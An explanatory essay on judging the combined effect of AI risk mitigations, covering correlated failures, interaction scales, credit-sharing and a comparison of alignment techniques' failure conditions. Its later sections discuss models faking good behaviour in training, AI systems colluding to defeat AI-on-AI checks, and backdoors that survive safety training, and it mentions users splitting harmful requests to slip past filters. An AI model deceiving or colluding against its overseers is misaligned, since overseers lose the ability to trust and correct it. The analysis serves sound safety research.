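# Evaluating the Combined Effect of AI Risk Mitigations

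## What a combined effect is and why separate ratings do not give it

Companies that develop AI systems use many measures at once to guard against misuse and malfunction. They train models to refuse harmful requests, filter what users type and what the model answers, watch accounts for signs of abuse, invite outsiders to search for weaknesses, and report incidents to regulators. Each measure sometimes fails, so a system's safety depends on what they achieve together, but most published evidence concerns one measure at a time.

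Suppose a developer's chatbot could help someone make a poison. Before release, an outside firm audited the system, and the developer fixed the faults it found. A filter blocks dangerous requests and answers, and a monitoring team looks for suspicious patterns across conversations and suspends accounts. Reviewers rated the audit, the filter and the monitoring separately, and found each one "effective". Nobody can work out from these three ratings how much risk is left.

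Suppose that with neither filter nor monitoring, 100 users a year would obtain usable instructions. The filter alone would stop 80 of them, and monitoring alone would stop 70. With both in place, 20 users would still succeed if monitoring catches only people the filter would have stopped anyway, but none would if it catches all 20 whom the filter misses. The separate figures are the same in both cases, so they don't determine the combined effect.

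The audit is harder to rate because it stops no users directly. Its value comes from the repairs that followed it. If the filter would have stopped only 60 users before those repairs and now stops 80, a reviewer who credits the audit with 20 users and the filter with 80 counts the same 20 users twice.

### Basic terms

A mitigation measure is any technical, organisational or legal step meant to lower the probability or severity of a harm from AI. "Safeguard" usually refers to technical measures. The chatbot example illustrates the other basic terms. Suppose someone has now tested the filter and the monitoring together and found that 12 of the 100 users get past both.

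| Term | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline risk | The risk that would exist without the measures under study | 100 users a year succeed |
| Residual risk | The risk that remains with the measures in place | 12 users a year succeed |
| Combined effect | The difference between baseline and residual risk when the whole set is in force | 88 fewer users succeed |
| Marginal contribution | The further reduction a measure brings when added to a given set of others | Monitoring stops 8 users whom the filter misses |
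| Overlap | Two measures stop many of the same cases, so the second adds less than it achieves alone | Filter and monitoring would each stop the same 62 users |
| Redundancy | Deliberate duplication, so that one measure can still prevent harm when another fails | The developer runs a second filter in case the first one crashes |
| Independence | The failure of one measure leaves the probability that another fails unchanged | Monitoring would miss 30 per cent of users, whether or not the filter had missed them |

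This developer's two safeguards tend to fail on the same users. Monitoring misses 30 users in 100 overall, but 12 of the 20 who get past the filter, or 60 per cent. If the failures were independent, only 6 users would get past both, so the true residual risk is double the estimate from multiplying the separate failure rates. A likely reason is that some users split a dangerous question into innocent-looking pieces, which give both the filter and the monitoring team little to notice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped produce, reports that this trick still sometimes works.

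The effectiveness of monitoring therefore depends on what other mitigations the developer has. Monitoring stops 70 users if there is no filter, but only 8 more if there already is one. A count of users also leaves out severity. If the 12 who get through are the most skilled and determined of the 100, they may account for most of the harm the whole group would have done.

### Kinds of measure and where they act

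The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Mapping AI Risk Mitigations* (2025) extracted 831 mitigations from 13 documents published between 2023 and 2025. It sorted nearly all of them into four groups: governance and oversight, technical and security controls, operational processes (the largest, with 295), and transparency and accountability. Many were listed without the risk they were supposed to reduce, so there is no baseline to compare them with.

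A coarser division into technical, organisational and legal measures is enough for thinking about combinations, if we also ask when each measure acts. Before release, developers can remove dangerous material from the training data and train the model to refuse. During use, they can filter inputs and outputs, monitor accounts, or confine an AI agent to a "sandbox", an environment from which it cannot directly affect the outside world. After an incident, they can shut the system down and use its logs to trace what happened.

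Organisational measures include red teams, who act as attackers to test a model before release, staff checks on customers who want access to sensitive functions, and incident plans that specify who investigates when something goes wrong. Legal measures include terms of use that forbid certain applications, the European Union's AI Act, and California's SB 53, which sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting.

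Many organisational and legal measures, like the audit in the example, work through other measures. A duty to report incidents does not itself block any requests, but it may lead a developer to repair a filter sooner, and the benefit then appears in the filter's figures. Technical safeguards that act in sequence are hard to rate separately for a different reason. A monitoring team at the end of the sequence deals mainly with users whom the earlier safeguards failed to stop, so a test on ordinary abusive users may overstate how many of the remaining users the team will catch.

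### Defence in depth and the Swiss cheese model

The usual argument for using many measures is defence in depth, which means arranging several layers of protection so that harm occurs only if all of them fail. The idea long predates modern AI, and much of it comes from nuclear engineering, where plants combine reliable normal operation with surveillance and emergency systems.

Its best-known illustration comes from James Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester who studied human error. *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020) traces how the picture arose. In 1987, Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a first version on a napkin in a pub; Wreathall drew overlapping planes and Reason put holes in them. Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, proposed the comparison with cheese in the early 1990s. The version most people know appeared in *Human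 error* (Reason, 2000), a *British Medical Journal* article that simplified the model for readers in medicine.

Each slice of cheese stands for a defence, such as an alarm, a trained operator or a written procedure. The holes are weaknesses in that defence, and they keep opening, closing and moving. A hole in one slice usually does no harm. An accident happens when holes in many slices "momentarily line up" and a hazard passes through them all.

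Reason gave two causes for the holes. Active failures are slips, mistakes and rule violations by people in direct contact with the system. Latent conditions are weaknesses that designers, builders and managers create, often years earlier, through decisions about matters such as staffing or equipment. Either can open holes in several slices at once. Reason's example is Chernobyl, where the operators switched off one safety system after another. For an AI developer, a rushed launch could shorten the audit, leave the filter badly tuned and start monitoring before the team has enough staff. A single condition that makes several measures fail together is called a common cause.

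The drawing shows none of this, and critics have faulted it for that. The safety researcher Nancy Leveson objected in 2011 that it assumes that the barriers are independent and that the holes line up partly at random. Larouzee and Le Coze reply that such critics address only the simplified drawing of 2000. A 1993 version included a separate path from management decisions directly to the condition of the barriers. Their defence is fair to Reason, who accepted that no experiment could refute the model and had never meant it as that kind of scientific theory. But although the model explains how layers can fail together, it gives no way to estimate how often they do.

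The Swiss cheese model needs a further adjustment to fit AI misuse. Perneger (2005), in *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents*, describes holes that open and close at random, and notes that the model emphasizes randomness rather than deliberate action. That suits a hospital, where errors such as giving a patient the wrong drug are accidental. People who misuse AI systems look for the holes on purpose, try again when they fail and share what works. Bengio and colleagues cite one project that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models from volunteers. The chance that holes line up by accident is therefore a poor measure of the risk from deliberate misuse.

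### The arithmetic of ten measures

What makes layering so attractive is a short calculation. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, begin with a single safety technique that fails one time in a hundred, a probability of 0.01. They then imagine replacing it with ten techniques that are each ten times less reliable, so that each fails with probability 0.1. If harm requires all ten to fail, and if their failures are independent, the probabilities multiply:

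0.1 × 0.1 × … × 0.1 (ten times) = 0.1¹⁰ = 0.0000000001

That is one failure in ten billion. Ten mediocre techniques have beaten one good technique by a factor of a hundred million.

Now suppose that the same ten techniques have the same failure rates, but their failures are perfectly correlated, so that whenever one fails, they all fail. The probability of harm is then 0.1, the same as with only one of them and ten times higher than with the one good technique at the start. The risk is a billion times higher than when the failures were independent, although each technique's separate rating is unchanged.

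Real sets of measures fall between these extremes, and formulas for partial correlation can show where if the necessary data exist. There are good reasons to doubt that AI safeguards lie near the favourable end. Dung and Mai point out that every technique depends on people who write code and on machines that can break. They also cite an experiment by Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in which three standard kinds of safety training together failed to remove a "backdoor", a hidden trigger that makes a model misbehave.

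Multiplying failure rates has a second condition, which is easier to overlook. The techniques must be redundant, meaning that each is intended to be enough by itself to prevent the harm. A filter may meet this condition, but an audit or an incident report does not, so assigning them failure rates and including those in the product gives a small but meaningless number.

The same arithmetic affects which measure a developer should add next. Suppose the existing protection fails one time in ten. Adding a measure that also fails one time in ten, in exactly the same cases, leaves the risk at 0.1. Adding one that fails half the time, but independently of the existing protection, lowers the risk to 0.05. Ranking the two candidates by their separate ratings would put them in the wrong order. For this reason, Dung and Mai argue that research should often favour techniques with unusual failure modes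 over techniques that fail less often but in the same conditions as the rest. They use "failure mode" to mean a condition under which a technique has a real chance of not working.

### What published frameworks leave unmeasured

Layering safeguards, known as defence in depth, is now the standard advice for managing AI risk. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, observed that developers were adopting this approach to limit the damage when individual safeguards fail. The full report, published by Bengio and colleagues in February 2026, illustrates the approach with a Swiss cheese diagram and states that current techniques have flaws but that layering them "can offer much stronger protection against risks". It compares this to using vaccines, masks and hand-washing against infection, where no single method is fully effective.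 It adds that defence in depth mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use, and may do less about systemic risks such as disruption of the labour market.

The claim is reasonable, though the word "can" is an important qualification. Bengio and colleagues define the layers as independent, but a developer would have to demonstrate that independence. Their survey of technical safeguards then assesses each one separately. They call content filters "very effective" at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though vulnerable to some attacks. They also consider adversarial training, which teaches a model to withstand attempts to trick it, effective, though problems with robustness persist. These entries don't show whether the attacks that defeat the filter also defeat the adversarially trained model, which is what a developer using both most needs to know.

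Developers' documents have the same gap. Anthropic described its planned protections for more dangerous models as a "multi-layered defense-in-depth architecture". Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires it to publish regular Risk Reports that analyse, for each threat, "the leftover risk after accounting for our mitigations", along with an overall assessment. Requiring this analysis of residual risk is an advance on listing safeguards, but the policy contains no method for working out the residual risk from the safeguards listed.

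Anthropic's list includes a case where a method would help. The company exempts some trusted users from its classifiers, the automated filters that block dangerous content. For those users, vetting replaces the filter instead of adding a second layer, so multiplying the two failure rates would badly understate the risk.

OpenAI takes a similar approach. In *Updating our Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), it promised reports on the strength of its safeguards, "consistent with our principle of defense in depth", and assigned an internal advisory group to assess residual risk. It has since begun to rewrite that framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Under a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI will not deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds sufficient measures. OpenAI says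 there that it estimates the probability and severity of several kinds of harm and weighs whether its safeguards are sufficient, but it does not explain how it would calculate the safeguards' combined effect.

Expert judgement may be the best tool available for some of this, and a company can reach a sound decision without a formula, but outsiders have little to check that judgement against. They lack the joint failure rate, which is the share of cases in which every measure fails, and the marginal contribution of each measure to the set already in place. Researchers have started to measure joint failures for some technical safeguards, but hardly at all for combinations that include audits, access rules and legal duties. Even if the residual risk were measured well, there would often be no limit to compare it with because, as Bengio and colleagues note, AI safety frameworks typically lack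 the explicit numerical risk limits found in aviation and nuclear power.

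## Stating the question: which risk, which baseline and which sets of measures

The combined effect of a set of measures has no definite size until someone specifies the two levels of risk being compared. Specifying them means deciding which harm to count and over what period, how the harm comes about, what the situation would be without the measures, how well people carry out each measure, and which sets to compare. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) warn that structural choices like these are difficult to revisit later.

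### The harm, the period and the path

Suppose a company sells an AI coding agent that criminals could use to attack computer networks. The company could count attacks, add up losses or estimate the probability of a disaster, and its choice can change which protective measure looks better. Without protection, the agent would assist 1,000 scams a year costing $10,000 each, and there would also be a 1 per cent chance each year of a single attack costing $2 billion. Expected annual losses would be $10 million from the scams and $20 million from the large attack. A measure that halves the scams would prevent 500 incidents and save $5 million a year, while one that halves the chance of the large attack would prevent nothing in most years but save an average of $10 million a year.

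*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) measures cyber harm as economic damage in US dollars over one year. California's SB 53 focuses on extreme risks, which Jackson and colleagues summarize as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

The size of the effect also depends on the period chosen. Suppose the chance of a large attack is 10 per cent a year with no measures and 4 per cent with them. Over one year, the measures remove 6 percentage points of risk. Over five years, if nothing else changes, the chance of at least one attack falls from about 41 per cent to about 18.5 per cent, a drop of more than 22 points. Other things probably will change in AI over five years, which is a good reason to prefer a short period. But a short period favours measures that act at once over those that take time to work,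 such as incident reporting, which may prevent nothing in its first year and a good deal by its third.

Murray and colleagues break the path from hazard to harm in each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that every step of an attack succeeds, and the damage that follows. Even without a quantitative model, this breakdown shows where each measure acts. Identity checks reduce the number of attackers who get hold of the agent, account suspensions cut short their repeated attempts, and a good emergency response limits the damage. An analysis that counts only successful attacks would therefore miss the benefit of the emergency response.

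Even within cybercrime there are too many paths to study them all. Murray and colleagues counted 560 combinations of attacker, target and method. They propose keeping those with historical precedent and dropping implausible ones, such as amateurs attacking well-guarded defence systems. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine scenarios. Jackson and colleagues caution that totals from such selections may be only lower bounds on the risk. The selection can also make a set of measures look more effective than it is, since measures that work well in the nine scenarios may push attackers towards one that was not modelled.

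### The baseline

"Baseline" has two meanings in this field. Murray and colleagues use it to mean the risk when attackers make little or no use of AI. When the aim is to evaluate measures, it means the risk when the AI system is in use without them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) uses the traditional term for this second baseline, "inherent risk".

Suppose the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack is 2 per cent without the coding agent, 10 per cent with the agent and no measures, and 4 per cent with both the agent and the measures. The combined effect of the measures is a reduction of 6 percentage points, from 10 to 4. The "marginal risk" of the protected agent, meaning the risk it adds to a world without it, is 2 points, because the baseline is then 2 per cent rather than 10.

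Some companies use a competitor's model as the baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) found that at least six of the thirteen organisations with published safety frameworks in October 2025 referred to this comparison, explicitly or implicitly. Anthropic and OpenAI argued that if a rival has released a similarly capable model with weaker protection, relaxing their own measures adds little to the total risk. This argument has some merit, because if the attackers whom the company blocks can switch to a rival's agent, its measures may lower the total risk only from 10 per cent to 9.

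Williams and colleagues nevertheless give good reasons for caution. A company rarely has enough information to judge a rival's capabilities and safeguards. Some harms grow with the number of users, and two models with different strengths may do more damage together than either could alone. Small increases can also accumulate. If each of five releases adds 1 point to the risk left by the one before, every developer can report a small marginal risk while the total rises by 5 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* finds that developers are inconsistent about which baseline they use, and recommends that they state whether their baseline includes the AI models already available.

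An evaluation should state the change in risk in absolute terms, whatever the baseline. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5 per cent increase in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent increase in deaths from shark attacks. The same applies to reductions, because halving a 10 per cent risk removes 5 percentage points, while halving a 0.01 per cent risk removes 0.005.

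Both kinds of baseline are hard to observe. Jackson and colleagues expect data on attacks made without AI to become scarcer as attackers adopt it. The world without measures is hard to observe because major developers normally release their models with safeguards already on. The most practical baseline is often the set of measures now in force, and the question becomes what one more measure would add.

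### How well people carry out each measure

"Account monitoring" could mean that staff read every alert within an hour, or that they are several weeks behind. Suppose monitoring lowers the risk from 10 to 5 per cent when staff read all the alerts. If they read only half, chosen at random, and the benefit shrinks in proportion, the risk falls to 7.5 per cent. Two experts who imagine different staffing levels will give different estimates of the risk even if they agree about everything else.

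An estimate can describe a measure as its designers intended it, as the company runs it today, or as it would perform against attackers who have studied it. Jackson and colleagues note that most current risk models are snapshots of one likely attack against an assumed state of the defences, although attackers and defenders both adapt.

The evaluation also needs to describe what would happen without a measure. If it had no identity checks, the company might sell the agent to anyone, or only to customers it already knew. The checks reduce risk much more in the first case.

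A usable question might therefore be how much adding account monitoring to identity checks would lower the probability that, within a year of release, someone uses the agent in an attack causing over $1 billion of damage. The question would assume that staff review every alert within a day and that attackers know this.

### More or less than the sum

Suppose the risk is 10 per cent with neither the identity checks (A) nor the monitoring (B), 6 per cent with A alone, 5 per cent with B alone and 4 per cent with both. Medical researchers collect the equivalent four figures in a factorial trial, which assigns patients at random to one treatment, the other, both or neither.

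From a starting risk of 10 per cent, A alone removes 4 percentage points and B alone removes 5. If these reductions added up, A and B together would remove 9 points and leave a risk of 1 per cent. A alone leaves 60 per cent of the original risk and B alone leaves 50 per cent, so if these fractions multiplied instead, the two together would leave 10 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 3 per cent.

*Design and analysis of factorial clinical trials* (Walter and Belo, 2023) describes both scales and a third that multiplies odds (the probability that an event happens divided by the probability that it doesn't). A fourth way to judge a pair of measures is to compare it with the better of the two alone.

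| Yardstick | Predicted risk with both | The actual 4 per cent is |
|---|---|---|
| Better single measure | 5% | 1 point lower |
| Adding the reductions | 1% | 3 points higher |
| Multiplying the remaining fractions | 3% | 1 point higher |
| Multiplying the odds | 2.9% | 1.1 points higher |

The pair reduces risk more than either measure alone but less than the other three predictions imply. Statisticians call a departure from the predicted combined effect an interaction. On the additive scale it is 4 − 6 − 5 + 10 = 3 points, where zero would mean no interaction. On the multiplicative scale it is (4 × 10) / (6 × 5) = 1.33, where 1 would mean none. Because the event is a harm, a positive interaction means that the pair leaves more risk than predicted on that scale.

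Now suppose both measures together had left 2 per cent. The pair would then have done worse than expected on the additive scale and better than expected on the multiplicative scale. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that whenever two measures both affect the outcome, the effect of one varies with the other on at least one of these scales. Anyone claiming that two safeguards "reinforce each other" therefore needs to specify the scale.

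Adding the two measures' separate reductions in risk is a sensible way to predict their combined effect if they stop entirely different attacks. But it can give impossible answers. If the baseline risk is 10 per cent, measures that separately remove 6 and 7 percentage points would together leave a risk of minus 3 per cent. Multiplying the fractions of risk that each measure leaves never gives a negative result, but it fits only measures that fail independently.

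Pharmacologists have argued about these yardsticks for decades. Their name for the multiplicative one is Bliss independence. If two drugs each hold tumour growth to 40 per cent of normal, for instance, Bliss independence predicts 16 per cent for the pair, as *Systems biology approaches for advancing the discovery of effective drug combinations* sets out. Drug researchers usually write it in terms of effects:

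combined effect = E(A) + E(B) − E(A) × E(B)

In the coding-agent example, the effects are 0.4 and 0.5, so the predicted combined effect is 0.7. That leaves 30 per cent of the original risk, which is again an absolute risk of 3 per cent.

Loewe additivity, the main alternative to Bliss, differs from the additive yardstick because it adds doses instead of effects. Foucquier and Guedj (2015), in *Analysis of drug combinations*, show why that matters with a drug that has a 25 per cent effect at a dose of 4 and a 91 per cent effect at a dose of 8. Suppose a chemist puts a dose of 4 in each of two tubes and treats them as different drugs. Adding the effects predicts 50 per cent for the pair, and Bliss predicts about 44 per cent. The true figure is 91 per cent, so by either measure the drug appears to have synergy with itself. Loewe additivity treats the pair as a single dose of 8 and predicts 91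 per cent, so it shows no synergy.

The comparison applies to AI only where a measure has something like a dose, such as the number of reviewers. If 20 reviewers from one team or 40 from another would each bring the risk down to 5 per cent, Loewe additivity predicts that 10 from the first and 20 from the second would together do the same, since 10/20 + 20/40 = 1. Most safeguards have no such scale. A second copy of a filter, with the same settings and applied to the same text, blocks the same requests as the first, so adding it does not reduce the risk further.

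Pharmacologists also disagree on when each model applies. *The many dimensions of combination therapy* (2024) assigns Bliss to drugs that act on different targets and Loewe to drugs that share one. Tang, Wennerberg and Aittokallio (2015), in *What is synergy?*, doubt that the mechanisms of real drugs support such a neat rule. They also describe a tendency to favour whichever model predicts the smaller effect, because it makes synergy easier to find. Synergy is likewise easier to find for an AI developer who multiplies instead of adding. Researchers at a 1992 conference in Saariselkä, Finland, agreed to write "Bliss synergy" or "Loewe synergy" and never just "synergy".

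Synergy is a poor goal because measures that work synergistically can still leave more risk than measures that overlap. Suppose two weak measures each lower the risk from 10 per cent to 9, and together they lower it to 7. This is below both the additive prediction of 8 per cent and the multiplicative prediction of 8.1. But A and B, which overlap heavily, leave a risk of only 4 per cent.

### Dividing the credit

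With both identity checks and monitoring in place, the risk is 6 percentage points lower than with neither. If the company introduced the checks first, they cut the risk from 10 per cent to 6, and monitoring then cut it to 4. If monitoring came first, it cut the risk from 10 per cent to 5, and the checks then cut it to 4. The same checks are therefore credited with a reduction of 4 points if they came first, but only 1 point if they came second.

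Epidemiologists face this problem when several causes contribute to a disease. *Partitioning the population attributable fraction for a sequential chain of effects* cites researchers who attributed 41.2 per cent of chronic cough to smoking and 51.2 per cent to smoking and workplace dust together. Dust receives the remaining 10.0 percentage points if it is counted after smoking, but if it were counted first, it would also receive any cases that needed both causes.

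One solution is to average over every possible order. In game theory the result is the Shapley value, after Lloyd Shapley, who devised it in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation among players. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described it as a player's "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". For mitigation measures, write R(S) for the risk that remains with the set S in place. The marginal contribution of measure i to that set is R(S) − R(S with i added), and its Shapley value is the average of this difference over all orders in which the measures could arrive. Two measures have only two orders:

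| Order | Credit to A | Credit to B |
|---|---|---|
| A first, then B | 10 − 6 = 4 points | 6 − 4 = 2 points |
| B first, then A | 5 − 4 = 1 point | 10 − 5 = 5 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | 2.5 points | 3.5 points |

The Shapley values add up to the combined effect of 6 points, and measures that always contribute equally receive equal credit. This makes them a fair way to share credit, but they can mislead a company deciding what to cut. Dropping the identity checks from the full set would raise the risk by 1 point, rather than their Shapley value of 2.5. The Shapley value also averages over orders that could never happen, such as repairs that come before the audit that prompted them. For causes that act in a chain, *Partitioning the population attributable fraction* favours following the causal sequence instead.

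The credit each measure receives also depends on the scale used for risk. Murray and colleagues calculated Shapley values in their cyber models, though for the factors that drive risk rather than for measures. Because those factors are multiplied together, the researchers used logarithms, which turn multiplication into addition. None of the four factors was the main driver in every scenario. In the example of A and B, switching to logarithms lowers A's share of the credit from 42 to 40 per cent. This difference is small, but it could be large if the interactions were stronger.

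### Too many sets to compare

Two measures can form four sets, counting the empty one, and each added measure doubles that number. The 27 measures in one survey of experts can therefore form more than 134 million sets, including 351 pairs and 8,436,285 sets of ten. An expert who spent one minute on each set of ten would need 16 years without a break.

Shapley values are even harder to compute, because the number of orders grows faster than the number of sets. Ten measures can be added in 3,628,800 orders. *Cooperative Security Against Interdependent Risks* (2022) shows that computing the exact value is hard even for some security problems with a simple structure. A random sample of orders gives a good approximation, and *Revisiting sequential attributable fractions* suggests using at least 1,000. Sampling solves the problem when a computer model can calculate R(S) for any set, but it hardly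 helps a company that has to test each set or ask experts about it, because adding 27 measures in 1,000 random orders produces more than 20,000 different sets.

The simplest way to reduce the number of sets is to group the measures. Five groups have only 32 sets and 10 pairs, while ten groups have 45 pairs. Jackson and colleagues use the same arithmetic to argue for models with few parameters. But grouping hides the effects of individual measures and how they overlap. If two of the three filters in a group duplicate each other, the evaluation won't reveal it, and the company will keep paying for both.

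A company can also test only plausible packages, such as its current measures, a cheaper version and a stricter one. Each result informs a decision that someone might make. But the company cannot separate the effects of measures that appear together in every package, and it will miss any unusual combination that would have worked better.

Removing one measure at a time from the full set takes only 28 tests for 27 measures and shows directly what the company would lose by dropping any single one. In the example, removing A loses 1 point and removing B loses 2, which accounts for only 3 of the pair's 6 points. The other 3 are overlap, which either measure can supply when the other is missing. Two perfect duplicates would both look worthless in this test, and a company that therefore removed both would lose all their protection. Adding one measure at a time to an empty set has the opposite fault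 of counting the overlap twice.

Fractional factorial designs, which statisticians developed for experiments with many factors, vary several measures at once but test only a chosen fraction of the possible sets. Three measures, A, B and C, have eight possible sets. A half-fraction could test A alone, B alone, C alone and all three together, so each measure is present in two tests and absent in two. The analyst estimates a measure's effect by subtracting the average risk in the tests with it from the average in the tests without it.

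Suppose C has no effect on the risk. The four tests then give risks of 6, 5, 10 and 4 per cent. The estimated reduction is 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 points for A and 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 points for B, which match their Shapley values. For C it is 5.5 − 7 = −1.5 points, so C seems to increase the risk even though it does nothing. This error arises because, with half the sets left out, the overlap between A and B can't be separated from the effect of C, a problem statisticians call aliasing.

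With a suitable design, testing 32 sets is enough to estimate a separate effect for each of 27 measures, provided interactions between them are negligible. For AI safeguards, that assumption is in doubt. Estimating all 351 pairwise interactions as well would take at least 379 sets, and this would still not measure interactions among three or more measures.

Each set also needs many cases. An interaction is a difference between two differences, so detecting one takes roughly four times as many cases as detecting a single measure's effect of the same size. Walter and Belo report that factorial trials are often too small to detect interactions. They cite a review of 44 such trials, only 18 per cent of which aimed mainly to study interactions. Some measures are also legally required, so a developer cannot switch them off for an experiment.

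## Finding shared weaknesses, dependencies and conflicts between measures

No company can test every combination of its measures, so it needs some idea in advance of which ones affect each other. People who know how the measures work can learn a lot about this by listing the ways each one fails and comparing the lists. The comparison shows which measures to test together and which failure rates not to multiply, though it doesn't produce a figure for the residual risk.

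### Comparing how measures fail

The comparison has five steps:

1. List each measure's failure modes.
2. Mark the failure modes that appear on more than one list.
3. Look for common causes by asking whether the measures rely on the same underlying model, training data, evaluation, staff or budget.
4. Note which measures need another one in order to work.
5. Note which measures undercut another one.

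Suppose the company that sells the coding agent has three measures against criminals: refusal training, a filter on requests and answers, and account monitoring. After the first two steps, its notes might look like this, where "weak" means that the measure has a real chance of failing:

| Condition | Refusal training | Filter | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is in a language that the training examples hardly cover | Weak | Weak | OK |
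| The criminal splits the attack into harmless-looking requests | Weak | Weak | OK |
| The criminal spreads the requests over many accounts | OK | OK | Weak |
| More alerts arrive than the staff can read | OK | OK | Weak |

Refusal training and the filter have the same two weaknesses. Monitoring has neither of them, so it seems to complement both.

The remaining steps may change this picture. Suppose the company built the filter from a copy of the agent's model and trained both on the same attacks. That would explain their shared weaknesses, and they probably share others that nobody has listed, because a disguise that fools one copy may well fool the other. Suppose also that the monitoring staff look only at accounts the filter has flagged. Monitoring then fails whenever the filter misses everything an account sends, so the two entries that made monitoring look like a good complement are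 wrong.

The effect of a common cause depends on what the measures share. Measures that share a model or training data tend to miss the same cases. Those that share staff or a budget tend to deteriorate at the same time. For example, a hiring freeze could leave the filter out of date and the alerts unread. A flaw in a shared evaluation skews the company's estimates for all the measures it covers. If the company's red team tests only in English, both refusal training and the filter will look better than they are, and comparing their results won't reveal the problem. Even a rare common cause can account for most of the cases in which all the measures fail.

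### Seven alignment techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai carried out the first two steps for seven techniques from AI alignment, the field that tries to keep AI systems from causing harm. They focused mainly on catastrophes involving highly capable systems. They considered only techniques that act through a model's training or design, and left out monitoring, safety evaluations and governance.

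Three of the techniques fit easily into the way companies already train their models. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people rate a model's answers and training favours the kinds they prefer. In reinforcement learning from AI feedback, another AI does the rating, following principles that people have written. In weak-to-strong generalisation, a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will outperform its supervisor at the task.

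The other four are less alike. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. Representation engineering identifies patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, and strengthens or suppresses them. "Scientist AI" is a proposal to build systems that explain and predict but do not pursue goals. In iterated amplification, a person splits a hard task into easier parts for weaker AI systems, trains a stronger system on the combined result, and repeats.

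The table below restates Dung and Mai's findings in plain words. A question mark means that they considered the answer unclear.

| Condition | Human feedback | AI feedback | Weak-to-strong | Debate | Representation engineering | Scientist AI | Iterated amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers will not or cannot bear the technique's cost | OK | OK | OK | ? | OK | Weak | Weak |
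| AI abilities become extreme or jump suddenly | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | ? | OK |
| Models start faking good behaviour early in training | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | Weak | OK | OK |
| AI systems collude with each other | OK | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | ? | OK |
| Training on one narrow task makes a model misbehave in general | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | OK | OK |
| Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | OK | OK |
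| Good behaviour in training does not carry over to new situations | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | Weak | OK | Weak |

Companies would pay for human feedback even if they were not concerned about AI risk, because it makes models more useful and less likely to insult customers. Scientist AI would probably be less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, which gives companies a reason to avoid it. Iterated amplification needs a person to break down every task.

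Human feedback breaks down when a model becomes so capable that people can no longer tell whether its answers are right. Debate is meant to help with this, since each side exposes the other's errors, but the judge still has to follow the argument. Dung and Mai mention the common comparison that gorillas could not judge a debate between humans. In weak-to-strong generalisation, each generation of models helps to supervise the next, so a sudden jump in capability could leave the supervisor too far behind.

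Collusion between AIs threatens techniques that use one AI to check another, but not human feedback, because people do the rating. Debate does well against faked good behaviour because, under idealised assumptions, honest debaters can provably win even against much stronger opponents. Scientist AI does well against it too, because a system without goals of its own has nothing to gain from deceiving anyone.

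The fifth condition comes from experiments in which models were trained to write insecure code and then misbehaved in many unrelated ways. Later work linked this misbehavior to patterns inside the models that resemble "evil" personas. Representation engineering could suppress such patterns, so Dung and Mai do not count this condition among the technique's weaknesses.

The three techniques that fit current practice share five of the seven weaknesses, and AI feedback and weak-to-strong generalisation have the same six. The three are alike and inexpensive largely because they all adjust a model that has already learned most of its abilities from a huge body of text, and assume that someone can judge answers more easily than produce them. The training process is therefore a common cause of their weaknesses, and a company that uses all three has much less protection than the number of techniques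 suggests.

Debate and representation engineering look much better as a pair, because the only condition that clearly makes both fail is the last one, when good behaviour in training does not carry over. Dung and Mai therefore recommend research on combining them. But they knew of no one who had built debate into a leading general-purpose model, and it is unclear whether adding a small amount of debate training to today's methods would prevent early deception.

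The pair also has two problems that the table does not show. First, one technique can make up for some of the other's weaknesses, but not for its cost. If debate is too expensive, the company is left with only representation engineering, however little that costs. Second, the conditions that defeat each technique may occur together. Faked good behaviour defeats representation engineering and collusion defeats debate, and models that are willing to fake good behaviour may also be more willing to collude. If they do both, neither technique can be relied on, even though the two weaknesses are in different rows.

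Some of the table's entries are themselves doubtful. According to the table, deception and collusion are not weaknesses of iterated amplification, but Dung and Mai warn in the text that systems built this way may be prone to both. The version they published in July 2026 has the same table and warning. If the warning is right, iterated amplification has four weaknesses instead of two, which undermines their description of it as one of the two techniques with the fewest. They also call extreme or sudden progress a weakness of Scientist AI in the text, but the table has a question mark there. They describe their analysis as "highly exploratory and uncertain", and that caution applies to these entries.

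### What a yes-or-no table cannot show

A table of this kind doesn't show how likely each condition is. Suppose two techniques share three weaknesses, each with a 1 per cent chance of arising, while another two share a single weakness with a 20 per cent chance. Counting shared entries would wrongly rank the first pair as more likely to fail together, when the chance that any of its three weaknesses arises is at most 3 per cent.

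The entries also don't show how likely a technique is to fail, since a "real chance" of failure could mean 5 per cent or 95 per cent. The number of shared weaknesses also depends on how the analyst divides up the conditions. Splitting "AI systems collude" into three kinds of collusion would triple the shared weaknesses counted under it without changing the risk.

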